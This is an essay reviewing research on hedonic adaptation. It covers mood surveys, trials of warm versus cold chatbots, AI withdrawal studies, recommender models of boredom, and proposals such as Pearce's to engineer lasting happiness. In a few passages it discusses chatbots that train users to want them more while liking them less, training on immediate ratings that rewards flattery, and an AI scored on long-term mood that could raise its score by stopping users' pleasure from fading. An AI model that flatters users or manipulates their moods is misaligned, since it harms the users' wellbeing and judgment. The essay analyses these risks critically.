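Mania changes energy, sleep and the speed of thought as well as mood, so the poor judgment that comes with it may not be due to happiness alone. The drive to act may do the most damage. A man who feels that everything is wonderful is more likely to put his savings into a restaurant if he also feels driven to act and hasn't slept for three days. Cameron, by contrast, is cheerful and calm. The comparison suggests that engineers who wanted to raise people's baseline mood would have to do so without changing how much people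 want things, and to check that people still took in bad news.

### The happiest people in ordinary surveys

Published case reports are not a representative sample of people with unusual moods. Portenoy's patient came to doctors' attention because she was in trouble, and Cameron because she needed surgery. A geneticist would not have noticed someone equally cheerful who never had an operation, so there may be other people with high baseline moods who live without difficulty. There may also have been people with Cameron's mutation who died of an injury they didn't feel. This selection bias is less of a problem for the evidence on missing pain, because doctors see the same unnoticed fractures in children who lost sensation for different reasons.

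Surveys can include people who never became patients. Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas (2007) examined whether the happiest people also do best in other ways. They used the World Values Survey, which covered more than 100,000 people in 96 countries, and several smaller studies, some of which followed people over time. People who rated their satisfaction at 10 out of 10 were the most likely to have stable relationships and to volunteer. But those who answered 8 or 9 had higher incomes and more education, and were more politically active.

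Oishi and his coauthors suggest that a little dissatisfaction pushes people to study or look for a better job, while in marriage it helps to be delighted with what one has. This fits the simulations, in which agents found more food when they were hard to please. It also fits the idea that fading pleasure motivates people, but only in some parts of life.

Another possible explanation is that ambitious people are both richer and harder to satisfy, in which case making them happier would not reduce their incomes. Some people also choose the top of any scale they are given. If people with less schooling do this more often, those who answer 10 will be less educated on average even if happiness has no effect on education. The longitudinal data only partly address the ambition explanation, because ambition comes before both happiness and income.

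The differences between the 8s and the 10s were also small compared with those between happy and unhappy people. On these figures, someone who moved from 5 to 9 would resemble people who do better in almost every respect. The survey therefore gives little reason to fear a moderate rise in the baseline, and some reason to doubt the value of raising it all the way to 10. That doubt holds only if income and education are goals in themselves. If they matter only because they make people feel better, the 10s are no worse off for having less of them, since they already feel better than the 8s.

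## Trials of AI systems meant to improve how people feel

Chatbots can affect people's moods without surgery or a rare mutation, and researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to use them. None of the trials so far has stopped anyone from adapting, but some have lasted long enough to show whether people keep enjoying a pleasant AI.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials of how a chatbot's warmth affects people over time. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second, 1,506 others talked to it once and answered questions again a month later. The researchers randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was, whether it could access their earlier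 conversations, and whether they discussed personal matters or British politics.

By warmth, Kirk and colleagues meant relationship-seeking behavior, such as jokes, professed emotions, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, another list of numbers that makes the replies warmer when added and colder when subtracted:

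steered state = ordinary state + λ × steering vector

They used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. In a separate check with 297 people, warmth rose steadily with λ while the replies stayed about equally coherent. All five versions ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model far behind current systems. A better model might give more useful help, so the results are stronger evidence about the effects of warmth than about how much AI can help people.

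The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Except for emotional health, the figures are points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Average advantage of warm versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Steady |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Shrank |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Shrank |
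| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD | Not tracked weekly |

People's enjoyment of the warm chatbots faded less than the fall from 11 points to 4 suggests. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3.2 points between the first conversation and the twentieth. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation, or about 3.6 points over the same period. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from higher ratings of the cold versions, which could also reflect hedonic adaptation, in this case to something mildly unpleasant.

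The steady helpfulness ratings make it less likely that people had simply grown tired of the survey or stricter with their scores, since either would probably have lowered those ratings too. People at first found conversations about personal matters 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but at the estimated rate of decline this advantage would have disappeared after about twelve conversations. Helpfulness ratings for the personal conversations fell even faster.

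People liked the moderately warm version, with λ at 0.5, more than the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own at a λ of 0.28. Developers who choose a style from people's first impressions would overestimate how much users will enjoy it a month later.

### A better mood but no better health

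The participants rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. The warm versions left them in a better mood than the cold ones, but this lift shrank by 0.12 points per conversation, or about 2.3 points over the month. The cold versions showed no significant decline.

At the end of the trial, people who had used warm chatbots scored no differently from people who had used cold ones on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The uncertainty interval for the difference ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so warmth probably had no important benefit on these measures. By comparison, the German cash payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations. Warmth also had no detectable effect on loneliness or social contact.

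In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics with a chatbot for a month. Those who discussed personal matters finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of those who discussed politics, which Kirk and colleagues suggest may be a missed opportunity more than direct harm. People who discussed politics also ended up in slightly better emotional health than people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once, while those who discussed personal matters did no better. However, people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. These comparisons can't show whether using a chatbot is better than using none, because everyone in the main trial used one.

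### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Over the month, participants became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster among users of the warm versions. Users of the warm versions also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points compared with users of the cold ones. A single conversation with a warm chatbot had no significant effect of this kind a month later.

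Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting that persists after liking has declined, as in some addictions. They sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen, to see how often this pattern occurred in individuals.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The 23 percent of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less include users of every version, even the coldest. Wanting rose in 68 percent of people and liking fell in 41 percent. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28 percent of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both, which is more than the 23 percent who did.

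The randomized comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. Among people who discussed personal matters with the warm version, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold version.

Sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting. Old friends may excite each other less over time and still hate to say goodbye. Kirk and colleagues reply that a deepening friendship should also make people feel better understood, but that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose their daily access, so part of it may have been a reaction to the ending rather than a craving that had been growing all month.

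The researchers also measured behavior by letting participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once. But users of the warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than users of the cold ones, so this test gives little support to the idea that warmth itself made people attached.

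### Advice and activities

To improve how people feel, an AI may need to change their lives rather than keep them company, but an AI's advice did not improve people's wellbeing in a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, according to *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the study talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later said they had followed its advice about health, careers and relationships. Whether people follow advice is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps them.

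A trial of an app called Flourish had a better result. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed 486 students at three American colleges for six weeks. Some got the app immediately, while the others went on a waiting list. The app asks students how they feel, offers a short conversation with a chatbot named Sunnie, then suggests an activity, such as taking a walk or complimenting someone. Students used it about three and a half days a week.

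The students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, and the difference grew from 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks to 0.33 after six. The app users also became less lonely and felt that they belonged more.

Part of the reason is that the students on the waiting list got worse. Their general contentment declined during the semester, while the app users' contentment did not. The users also became calmer, but their positive feelings as a whole did not rise significantly. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression or anxiety.

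Cachia and colleagues compared the app with nothing, so some of the benefit could come from students feeling supported or expecting to improve. Two members of the team work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third holds shares in it. Six weeks is also a short time to look for adaptation, since the Americans who received $1,000 a month felt better for about a year before their advantage disappeared.

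Sunnie suggests varied activities, many of which involve other people, whereas users in Kirk's trial heard much the same pleasant tone of voice every day. This contrast could matter because Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky's model predicts that variety slows fading. But the two trials differed in so many other ways that only a direct comparison could show whether the activities made the difference.

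### Five days with an AI, and two weeks without one

Developers might also try to keep a chatbot appealing by giving it information about its users. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version used summaries of earlier conversations, another used a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. The 992 people who finished felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful. Both increases were about the same whether or not the chatbot had personal information.

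Akbulut and colleagues' trial lasted only five days. In Kirk's, people felt less and less understood over four weeks, but the first weekly measurement came after several conversations. Both results would make sense if closeness grows for a few days and then declines. In that case, a developer who ran only the shorter trial would conclude that the relationship was steadily improving. Neither trial found that the chatbot's memory did much to keep people interested. In Kirk's, it had no effect on how engaging people found the chatbot or on how fast that changed.

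Akbulut and colleagues did not report effects on mood, but they found a possible downside. After five days, people who had used the version with memory or the version with no personal information were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Users of the version based on the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts.

Taking AI away can reveal drawbacks that its users haven't noticed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly to get things done, and few of their conversations concerned relationships, but loneliness still fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. Some had asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have typed.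 Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state. If ChatGPT had once improved their mood and they had since gotten used to it, Helson's formula would predict that their mood would fall below normal when they lost it. Perhaps it had never improved their mood much, or the extra company made up for the loss. The trial also excluded anyone unwilling to stop for $40 a week, and those people might have missed it most.

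### Six months of ordinary use

Trials usually end long before people finish adapting to a new technology, so researchers also survey ordinary users. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) examined about 2,000 users of the company's AI model, Claude, and found that their wellbeing was more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) reports that people who used AI deliberately scored higher on wellbeing. It also reports that 86 percent called their use deliberate, but 38 percent sometimes used AI out of habit.

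The company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again six months later. According to a Chinese account of the study, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), the only measure of wellbeing that changed significantly was how capable people felt. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on average, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Yet 80 percent of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one.

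Adaptation could explain this. Someone who writes her first working program with Claude's help may be thrilled in March and no longer excited by it in September, even though she can still do it. She may also have raised her standard for what a capable person can do, which would be a scale shift. Or her skills may have declined, as a quarter of the youngest users said one of theirs had. Without a comparison group, the survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and most of the original participants did not answer the second time.

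Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from the study whether AI affects wellbeing or wellbeing affects how people use AI. The same problem affects a survey, described by Harvard Kennedy School, of more than 20,000 American adults. In that survey, people who used AI more were also more depressed, anxious and irritable. Lonely or depressed people may turn to chatbots for comfort, which would produce this pattern even if the chatbots helped them a little.

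### How recommender systems handle boredom

Designers of recommender systems, which choose songs or videos for people, have dealt with fading enjoyment for longer than designers of chatbots have. In 2021, Liu Leqi and colleagues proposed a model called rebounding bandits. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with uncertain rewards, like the slot machines in Dubey's experiments. In the rebounding version, an option's reward shrinks with each consecutive time the program chooses it, and recovers while the program chooses other options.

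Suppose Maya's boredom with a singer starts at 0, goes up by 1 each time she listens, and halves overnight. Her enjoyment is the singer's appeal minus four times her boredom. Her favorite singer has an appeal of 10, and another has 8.

| | Favorite every day | Alternating singers |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Day 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Day 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Day 4 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Long-run average | 6 | 7.7 |

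The program gives Maya 28 percent more enjoyment in the long run by alternating between the singers, even though she likes one of them less. It has to plan ahead, because playing her favorite singer today makes that singer less enjoyable tomorrow, but it doesn't have to change how quickly she gets bored.

Boredom of this kind goes away after a break, whereas someone who has adapted to a higher salary cannot easily take a week off from it. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, modeled longer-lasting changes in taste. Their example is Alice, who doesn't like sports but keeps getting sports videos. If mere exposure makes people like things, her taste moves a fixed share of the way toward sports with each video:

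new taste = old taste + γ × (video − old taste)

Here γ sets the size of the share. With mere exposure, a system could teach Alice to love sports by repeatedly showing them to her. In the model of hedonic adaptation, her ratings return to her personal baseline whatever the system shows her, so it could never improve them for long.

People probably adapt to some improvements and keep benefiting from others. Curmei and colleagues cite experiments in which enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and happiness with a sticker fell by 4.5 points in three days. But to support the claim that people return to a baseline, they repeat a common misreading of Brickman's 1978 study, that it found major life events hardly affected happiness. A recommender that assumes people adapt completely could therefore give up on improvements that would have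 lasted.

Curmei and colleagues also warn that measures of engagement and variety may not show whether a recommender serves people well. A system could space out Alice's videos so that she never tires of watching, even though she would rather spend her evenings with friends.

### Training for next month instead of the next reply

Developers usually train chatbots on people's immediate judgments. A rater picks the better of two replies, and training makes similar replies more common. Anderson and colleagues argue that this rewards flattery and reassurance even when a user needs to hear something unwelcome. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for its effects on long-term wellbeing, such as less regret and steady progress toward a person's goals.

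Anderson and colleagues propose measuring outcomes later partly because of hedonic adaptation, since an AI that aims for momentary boosts may never produce lasting ones. This is a good reason only if some gains last. If people always returned to the same baseline, a questionnaire six months later would show no benefit from anything. Diener's revised treadmill theory, which they cite, allows baselines to change, so it supports their proposal better than the original theory would.

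Later outcomes are difficult to measure, partly because small effects require large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two chatbots, researchers need about 6,300 people for each. A company with millions of users could find that many, but it would still not know which replies to reward, because a user may receive hundreds in a month and a better mood at the end doesn't show which of them helped.

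Measuring mood later would also give an AI a new reason to interfere with adaptation. Suppose a compliment lifts someone's mood by 2 points for one evening. An AI scored a month later would get none of the credit it would have gotten that evening. It could raise its score by offering something more lasting, such as help finding a job, or by stopping the lift from fading, if it had the means.

Anderson and colleagues do not propose such a machine. They define wellbeing broadly, as how well a person functions and how their life goes, rather than as pleasant moments. They also want users to choose the AI's role, receive reasons when it disagrees with them, and be able to overrule it. These conditions restrict what the AI does in a conversation, but a system with a poorly chosen long-term score could meet them and still flatter people, only more gradually.

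### What lasting enjoyment might have hidden

Kirk's trial is relevant to the idea that fading helps people correct their mistakes. On the first day, the warm chatbot seemed much better than the cold one. After a month, most of that advantage had gone, and the warm chatbot had not improved users' emotional health. The fading brought people's enjoyment closer to the chatbot's actual benefit. If a system had kept enjoyment at its first-day level, users would have had less reason to wonder whether the conversations were worth their time, and a developer who looked only at enjoyment would have judged the chatbot a success.

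This is an inference, because no trial has removed adaptation and then tested whether people notice problems later. The participants also couldn't switch chatbots, so the trial doesn't show that declining enjoyment would have led them to a better choice.

People also had information besides the fading of their enjoyment. From the start, they rated the warm chatbots as no more helpful than the cold ones, even while enjoying them more, so they could apparently judge usefulness separately from pleasantness. Researchers likewise learned about emotional health from questionnaires rather than from the decline in engagement.

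Someone who cares only about experienced wellbeing could object that lasting delight wouldn't have hidden a failure, because if the chatbot had kept people in a better mood all month, it would have done them good. The questionnaires might well have shown that benefit. The objection is right about mood, but a person who still felt delighted might have been slower to notice that the advice was poor or that they had stopped calling their friends, and those losses could reduce their wellbeing later.

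Fading pleasure also failed to protect everyone. Some people wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less, and warm versions made this more common. For these people, the warning that the pleasure was fading did not make them want to stop. Many of the people who gave up AI for two weeks had used ChatGPT long enough for any novelty to wear off, but that had not led them to discover that they would be less lonely without it.

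Without altering anyone's brain, researchers could test whether fading enjoyment helps people correct errors. They could give one group a chatbot with a fixed style and another group a chatbot that varies its style to stay enjoyable. After a few weeks, without telling participants, they could make both chatbots' advice slightly worse on harmless subjects such as recipes or train times. If fading does help, the group whose enjoyment had lasted should take longer to notice the change and be less willing to switch to a better chatbot.

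## Proposals for engineered lasting happiness

David Pearce, the philosopher who wants to end suffering with biotechnology, would directly change how happy people are able to be, which none of those chatbots did. In *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), adapted from his lectures, he proposes to keep the hedonic treadmill but greatly raise the level of happiness it returns people to. People would still feel better at some times than others, and these differences would guide their choices, but an ordinary day would feel better than the best moments of people's lives do now.

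Pearce's argument is a verbal version of the constant-shift result. He writes that intelligent behavior depends on sensitivity to differences in how good things feel, not on a person's overall level of happiness. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could enjoy both far more and still choose Mozart.

Pearce had once wanted to go further, urging readers of *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) to "sabotage" the feedback mechanisms behind the treadmill. He predicted that boredom would become impossible, and that every second could bring the thrill of seeing something for the first time. But he also promised "gradients of bliss" in the same book, so he apparently wanted happiness to keep varying without fading over time.

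The table uses invented numbers to show how Nora's mood might vary under each plan. Zero is neutral, and +10 is the best anyone feels today.

| | Ordinary day | First week in a new job | Same job a year later | Day a friend dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | +3 | 0 | −8 |
| Raised baseline (Pearce, 2007) | +20 | +23 | +20 | +12 |
| Raised baseline without fading (Pearce, 1995) | +20 | +23 | +23 | +12 |
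| Uniform maximum | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |

Pearce's 2007 plan keeps hedonic adaptation. Nora still gets used to her job, with her mood twenty points higher than now. But she also feels better on the day her friend dies than anyone alive has ever felt. His 1995 plan removes adaptation but still lets some experiences feel better than others. Uniform bliss removes both adaptation and these differences, so no choice feels better to Nora than any other.

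Pearce rejects uniform bliss for the foreseeable future. He argues that people whose reward centers were constantly stimulated would become insensitive to their surroundings and would not want to raise children. He leaves uniform bliss open as a possibility for the distant future, in case machines take over everything dull or unpleasant. In *A World Without Suffering?*, Pearce (2009) calls raising the hedonic set point a radically conservative strategy, because people could keep most of their present preferences.

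### Two theories in one phrase

Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* quotes Pearce as saying that no improvement in people's surroundings can "cheat the hedonistic treadmill" and permanently move the brain's set point. *The Hedonic Treadmill and Set-Point Theory in David Pearce's Abolitionist Project* objects that this combines two separate theories, one that people adapt to events and another that their genes determine the level they return to. The essay argues that Pearce uses the first to dismiss social reform, the second to argue that only genetic change will work, and both to design his alternative.

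The two need separate evidence, and the case against social reform is the weakest. Pearce writes that people left quadriplegic by an accident are typically no unhappier six months later than they were before it, which is the common misreading of Brickman's 1978 study. Some changes in circumstances evidently do have lasting effects. The Germans who received €1,200 a month stayed more satisfied throughout the period measured, and men who stayed unemployed remained dissatisfied.

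The argument that only genes can move the baseline is also doubtful. The essay cites the psychologist Robert Cummins, who puts people's set points between 71 and 90 on a 100-point scale and estimates that each person's wellbeing moves within a range of 18 to 20 points. If good circumstances could keep someone near the top of their range instead of the bottom, they would gain about five times as much wellbeing as the average German gained in the first year of marriage, without genetic changes. The essay also mentions a serotonin gene variant that seems to have opposite effects in different cultures, but this is weak evidence because large later studies found little sign that the variant affects depression.

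The essay also describes a tension in the design. Pearce's proposal requires a set point stable enough to need genetic engineering, yet flexible enough for genetic engineering to move it. This tension is less serious than it sounds, because a system can resist outside disturbances and still have an adjustable setting, as a thermostat does. But nobody knows whether the brain's baseline mood can be adjusted separately from its responses to events. A gene might raise a person's average mood by weakening their response to bad news, which would change both the baseline and the gradient. Jo Cameron's freedom from panic suggests that this can happen.

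### Embryos, genes and electrodes

Pearce expects the change to come through parents. He asks his audience to imagine choosing the mood settings of their future children, and supposes that nearly everyone would choose happy ones, if only because they are more fun to raise. In practice, parents who screen embryos can choose only among the ones they have. The expected gain from picking the embryo with the highest genetic score for wellbeing is

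gain in standard deviations = *i* × √(R² / 2)

R² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. The formula halves it because siblings differ less from each other than strangers do. The factor *i* measures how far the best embryo in a batch exceeds the average, and is about 1.54 for a batch of ten. The last column converts the gain into points of life satisfaction on the German scale.

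| Share of differences explained | Gain | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.11 SD | 0.2 |
| 5 percent | 0.24 SD | 0.4 |
| 36 percent | 0.65 SD | 1.2 |

Early genetic scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in wellbeing. Even a lasting gain of 0.2 points from embryo selection would add up to 16 point-years over an eighty-year life, compared with about half a point-year from five years of marriage. But wellbeing has a heritability of 0.36, and even a score that captured all of the genetic influence would leave the child well within today's range. One generation of selection therefore can't produce anything like the second row of Nora's table.

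Copying Cameron's mutation would be a larger step. Selection can't do it, because almost no parents carry the FAAH-OUT deletion, so engineers would have to edit genes or imitate the effect with a drug. In *Every Child is a Genetic Experiment*, Pearce asks whether two small genetic changes could get rid of most of the world's pain, and answers "just conceivably."

The best-known organized attempt is the Far Out Initiative, named after the gene. The group aims to make something like Cameron's condition available to people and farm animals. When the blog Astral Codex Ten published its *Profile* of the group in 2024, the work was at the research stage, with no treatment ready to test on people. The profile also describes other possible models, including an Italian family with a mutation in a gene called ZFHX2 and a Pakistani family with one in SCN9A. The Pakistani mutation is also a warning.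 James Cox and colleagues, who identified it in 2006, had first heard of a boy who put knives through his arms as a street performer. He died at about fourteen after jumping off a roof.

According to the profile, the children who survive such conditions often notice pain but don't mind it much. That is closer to what Pearce wants, because they still get the information that pain provides. But a parent would have to persuade a small child to care about it.

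Pearce sees drugs as a stopgap. His favorite precedent is iproniazid, which doctors gave to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s. After a few weeks many became exceptionally happy, and Pearce reports that the effect didn't wear off as the effects of recreational drugs do. He denies that the patients were merely glad to be recovering, but this is hard to confirm without a comparison group who recovered on another drug.

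Brain stimulation also has defenders. *Wireheading Done Right* tries to model the negative feedback behind the hedonic treadmill, and distinguishes excited, "fast" euphoria from calm, "slow" euphoria. If the feedback that weakens one kind doesn't affect the other, a device could alternate between them, much as Maya's music program alternated between singers. Even if that doesn't work, the distinction helps separate mania, which is fast, from Cameron's cheerfulness, which seems to be slow.

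### Would happy people still do anything?

Pearce thinks that happier people would be better motivated. He argues that depressed people get stuck in a rut, whereas more dopamine makes people explore and find more things worth doing. His models are people with a hyperthymic temperament, who are always unusually cheerful without being manic. He describes them as energetic and productive. He also thinks that engineers could keep something that works like discontent but doesn't feel unpleasant.

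Relying on dopamine is risky. If Robinson and Berridge are right that dopamine drives wanting rather than liking, extra dopamine could make people busier without making them happier, and a large excess might look like mania. Hyperthymic people are better evidence, although the ones who come to mind are probably those whose cheerfulness turned out well.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem, and asks what would be left to motivate people. Machines would take over people's jobs, and would also be better at shopping, choosing presents, and perhaps raising children. In such a world, it would matter much less that fading happiness motivates people.

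Bostrom regards pleasure as the easiest part of the problem, since people who could redesign their own minds could simply give themselves more of it. He distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. Engineers could abolish the feeling and leave a man delighted to count blades of grass forever. Bostrom adds other things that might make such a life good, including rich experiences, activities done for their own sake, self-imposed purposes like those of golfers, and ties to other people and to traditions. Someone who cares only about experienced wellbeing could reply that the man counting grass lacks nothing.

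Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had criticized Hibbard's happiness machine, considers removing hedonic adaptation to good events in a series of essays on fun from 2008 and 2009. He hesitates for two reasons. Good events may feel good partly by comparison with lesser ones, and removing adaptation comes close to tampering with boredom, which he wants to keep. An ideally efficient machine would search for the best activity and then repeat it forever, whereas people want to move on. Yudkowsky thinks a future without that trait would lose most of what makes it worth having.

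He asks instead whether life could keep improving faster than people got used to it, and tests the idea with a joke about orgasms. Suppose that each year's best has to beat the last by 10 percent. By his rough estimate, an orgasm could grow by a factor of 10⁴⁷ before the chemicals involved collapsed into a black hole. Since

1.1ⁿ = 10⁴⁷ when n ≈ 1,136

the improvements would run out in less than 1,200 years. The limit applies only if people notice improvements in proportion to what they already have. If the same fixed improvement every year were enough, it would use up the available room far more slowly. Yudkowsky's own hope was for variety and growing ability more than for brute intensity.

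### Does pleasure need pain?

The psychologist Brock Bastian thinks Pearce's project would not achieve its own goal. In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), he observes that a hot tub is pleasant at first and then merely warm, and that jumping into a cold pool brings the pleasure back. He concludes that endless pleasure would fade, and that people would hardly recognize it as pleasure with nothing to compare it to.

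The first point doesn't count against a raised baseline, because Pearce expects pleasures to fade even with one. When the novelty of Nora's new job wears off, she falls from +23 to +20. The second point doesn't show that anyone needs pain, because a fall from +23 to +12 is also a contrast. Bastian may be right that sharper contrasts give greater pleasure, but he would have to show that the low point must be unpleasant, not just lower.

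Pearce's own reply is weaker. He points to rats that press a lever for electric current and apparently need no low to appreciate the high. But lever-pressing may show only that the rats want the current, so it is poor evidence of how the current feels.

Bastian's best evidence is an experiment at Ohio State University with 167 students, who took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo. An hour later they rated forty pictures, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Those who took paracetamol rated the unpleasant pictures as less unpleasant and the pleasant ones as less pleasant, and they felt less emotion at both. The drug made no difference when some of them judged how much blue the pictures contained, so it had not simply made them careless with the scale.

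Pearce has to avoid this flattening of the gradient. Paracetamol is also more relevant to his proposal than it seems, because the body turns some of it into a substance that acts on the anandamide system, which Cameron's mutation affects. But a single dose of one drug can't show that pain and pleasure always weaken together. Anyone testing a drug based on FAAH-OUT could repeat the picture experiment, and it would be a reason for concern if the pleasant pictures lost their appeal.

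Bastian also describes a study in which Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed volunteers film clips lasting 30 or 90 seconds. The volunteers' overall ratings depended mainly on the most intense moment and the last one, and hardly at all on length. If people remember their lives the same way, they might remember a year of delight as little better than a week of it. The longer delight would greatly increase their experienced wellbeing but might barely raise their life satisfaction, which relies on memory.

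Finally, Bastian appeals to the paradox of hedonism, the old idea that people who aim directly at happiness fail to reach it. He cites Jonathan Schooler and colleagues, who argued that checking one's progress toward happiness brings disappointment, which makes happiness harder to reach. A child born with a high baseline would not need to check. The argument applies better to a wellbeing maximizer that asked people every week whether they had become happier.

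### Happy people and bad news

The objection that people would become complacent about danger is harder to answer. Nora at +12 might not bother to find out why her friend died, even if the cause was a gas leak in the building where she lives. Pearce replies that engineers can preserve the functions of pain and anxiety as dips in wellbeing, so the smell of gas would still make Nora feel worse than she did a moment before.

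Raising the baseline could work if a fall from +20 to +12 moved people as strongly as a fall from 0 to −8 does now, but nobody has tested this. The constant-shift result shows that it can work for an agent that adds up rewards. The result also suggests that a higher baseline would make people more careful with their lives, as it did Ruth on her climb. If the dips were too shallow, people would fail to avoid harm, like those who burn themselves because they feel no pain.

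A reader of Pearce's guest posts in 2009 also suggested that minds might not need feelings for motivation. A program can act on a formula without enjoying anything. Pearce welcomed this idea because people could then leave warnings to artificial devices and feel sublime all the time. Brand's leprosy patients switched off their alarms, which suggests that such a device would have to act on its own when its owner wanted to ignore the warning.

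Another reader worried that treatments to increase trust would leave people open to being cheated. Pearce conceded that people with different genes might never be able to trust each other completely, but asked what it would mean to be "suckered" once everyone controlled their own pleasure. It would mean the same as it does now, because a blissful woman can still be tricked into signing away a house she may need later.

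### Minds that evolution did not design

All these plans assume that pleasure can become far stronger than it is today. Many people believe that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good, which might suggest a natural limit on pleasure. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, argued in a 2012 essay that the difference probably comes from evolution. A gazelle caught by a lion may lose the chance to raise four more calves, but no single meal can add more than a small fraction of a calf. Selection therefore favored animals whose worst pains were very strong. The designer of an artificial mind faces no such imbalance, and Shulman saw no clear reason why a given amount of energy should produce more pain than pleasure.

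Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave another explanation in *Hedonic Asymmetries* (2020). If an animal's reward system sometimes makes errors, an animal wrongly punished for eating a harmless berry avoids that berry and loses little, but one wrongly rewarded for licking a stone keeps licking it until it starves. Natural selection therefore acted against errors that led to easy pleasure, with no comparable pressure against errors that led to misery. Christiano suggests that boredom and a distaste for meaningless pleasures are two of the general defenses that evolved against easy pleasure.

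On this account, the fading of pleasure is a security measure. An engineer who switched it off would reopen the loopholes it had closed. For example, a slot machine would stay as exciting as it was on the first evening. Raising the baseline would leave the protection in place. Christiano is still optimistic. He expects that wiser people could create lasting good experiences, though with difficulty, because evolution's defenses only had to stop animals from finding loopholes. Both arguments remove a reason for pessimism, but they do less to show that anyone can build intense pleasure, since nobody knows what makes a brain state pleasant.

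In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom apply this thinking to software and list ways a digital mind might gain more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. It could run faster, cost less to support and copy itself quickly. Designers could also give it a wider range of feeling, tilt that range toward pleasure, or leave out the habituation that limits human enjoyment. A maximizer that counted every mind would then do far more good by building such minds than by altering people. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a compromise could still give humans most of what they want, even if the new minds received 99.99 percent of a vastly richer world's resources.

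### Euphorics for language models

No one knows whether any existing program feels anything, but researchers have tried to make language models happier in a limited sense. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2026) studied what they call functional wellbeing, meaning that a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad. They estimated it mainly from the model's choices between pairs of experiences, and set zero at the estimated boundary between good and bad. Conversations about positive personal reflection scored +2.30, coding +0.70, tedious tasks −0.33 and attempts to break the model's safety rules −1.63. Larger models were consistently less happy than smaller ones from the same company.

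The researchers then searched for inputs that models would prefer to anything else, and called them euphorics. For images, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels thousands of times toward what the model preferred. The results look like static to a person, but models described them as pictures of kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman with a laughing baby. One text euphoric lists sunlight through leaves, fresh bread and a loved one's hand.

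A language model's weights usually stay the same between conversations, so an image that affects it today should have the same effect in a new conversation next year, unless the model keeps a memory of earlier conversations. In that respect, a language model already resembles a mind without hedonic adaptation.

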